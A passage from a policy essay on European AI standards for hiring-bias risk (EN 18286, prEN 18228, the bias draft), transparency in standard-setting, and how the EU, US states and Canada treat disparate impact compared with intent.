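National members rejected the draft of EN 18286 in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and produced 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish. The standards bodies revised the draft and adopted it on 12 July. It became applicable in October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

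CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard mainly to Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers the provider's quality management system. A vendor can therefore follow the standard and run its procedures well while its screener still rejects too many qualified women. The October 2025 draft, reproduced in part in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defined effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". That definition combines compliance monitoring with the effectiveness check. If the planned result is "all recruiters trained by June", the vendor could call its measure effective without looking at any hiring decisions.

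The bias draft should address the problem more directly. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, the draft covers bias in data and in models, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording is worrying if it lets companies decide which bias counts, since a vendor could leave age out of its specification. However, the scope also refers to the AI Act, which should limit that freedom, and the text can still change.

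### What the risk management draft asks for

The draft of prEN 18228 comes nearest to a standard of proof. The supermarket chain's vendor would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the vendor sets criteria under it. For example, qualified women's pass rate must be within five points of qualified men's.
2. The vendor writes a test plan with objectives, methods and a schedule, and keeps it in the risk management file. It may also test under real-world conditions.
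3. It adds a control, such as removing the career-gap penalty, and verifies it.
4. It evaluates the residual risk against the criteria, then judges the system's overall residual risk.
5. After release, it collects and reviews information on how the system performs, and acts if a control no longer works.

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines verification as confirming through objective evidence that "specified requirements have been fulfilled", so the evidence a vendor needs depends on how it words the requirement. For "the penalty is removed", 200 résumé pairs are enough, but "the gap is at most five points" requires outcomes for real applicants. An authority should insist on at least one requirement that has to be verified with real outcomes, because the draft also expects providers to monitor the effectiveness of their controls.

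The criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One vendor could set its limit at five points and a competitor at 15, and both could complete every step. The draft tells providers to consider the state of the art, which gives an authority grounds to object to the higher limit if most competitors stay within five points. But it defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, not the latest research, so a promising method such as editing a model's internal representations might not count for years.

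### Who should settle questions of rights

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, give the case for and against leaving these matters to standards bodies. Technical experts can update a standard faster than legislators can amend a law, and a cited standard gives companies legal certainty. But specialists disagree about what bias is, and the answer depends on context. A standard may be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the range of systems it covers. Committees with mainly technical expertise also have a weak claim to decide how much discrimination risk the public should accept.

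Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, made a related complaint about transparency to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the complaint was that the standards bodies need not publish who takes part or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission has not ensured balanced representation. In April, Anjinho (2026), the Ombudsman, asked to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. On 27 November, her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), which asks the Commission to make improvements.

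The standards bodies say that European AI standardisation has drawn its widest participation so far, including small firms, academics and campaign groups. But CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* also explains that in October 2025 they gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. They also agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry went well, and to leave any remaining comments for the next version. Companies need the standards before the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, but a hurried committee may postpone comments on rights.

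The draft standard prEN 18228 leaves the most political question, what level of risk is acceptable, to the provider, whose claim to speak for the public is weaker than the committee's. Under the AI Act, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications if standards don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. A public body would then be answerable for any limit on risk in them. Following the specifications also gives a presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

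### Whether a gap without intent counts

All of this assumes an unjustified gap matters even if nobody intended it. The US federal government has largely stopped accepting that. President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against it, and the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override similar state laws.

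The EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, closed most of its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025, leaving workers to sue for themselves. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds. Under the 2026 legal opinion against the Uniform Guidelines, disparate-impact liability is itself unconstitutional. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII.

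Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever the intent. New Jersey's detailed disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, cover automated hiring tools. California's employment rules and Massachusetts' settlement with Earnest also treat unequal results as a legal problem.

Meding explains that EU law does not require intent even for direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact, can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

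Canada's Supreme Court took a similar view in 1985. The retailer Simpsons-Sears required a saleswoman, Theresa O'Malley, to work on Saturdays, which her religion forbade. The court found discrimination although the company had intended none. Employers can justify a rule like this by showing that it is reasonably necessary and that they could not accommodate the person without undue hardship. In a 2020 case on constitutional equality rights, the court declined to set a minimum statistical disparity that a claimant must show.

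Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that gaps have many innocent causes, and that employers will quietly use hiring quotas to avoid being sued. The justification defence only partly answers them, because proving that a test predicts job performance is slow and expensive, and equalising the numbers may be cheaper. Regulators should respond by telling employers clearly what evidence would justify a gap, rather than by ignoring gaps.

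An intent standard also gives companies little reason to fix the bias they find. In 1979 the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans that overwhelmingly favoured men. It held that, under the Constitution, knowing a policy will disadvantage women is not the same as adopting it in order to disadvantage them. By that reasoning, an employer could learn that its screener rejects qualified women, keep using it because it is cheap, and still not be guilty of intentional discrimination. In Illinois, Toronto or Berlin, a test report showing those rejections could help the applicants win their case.
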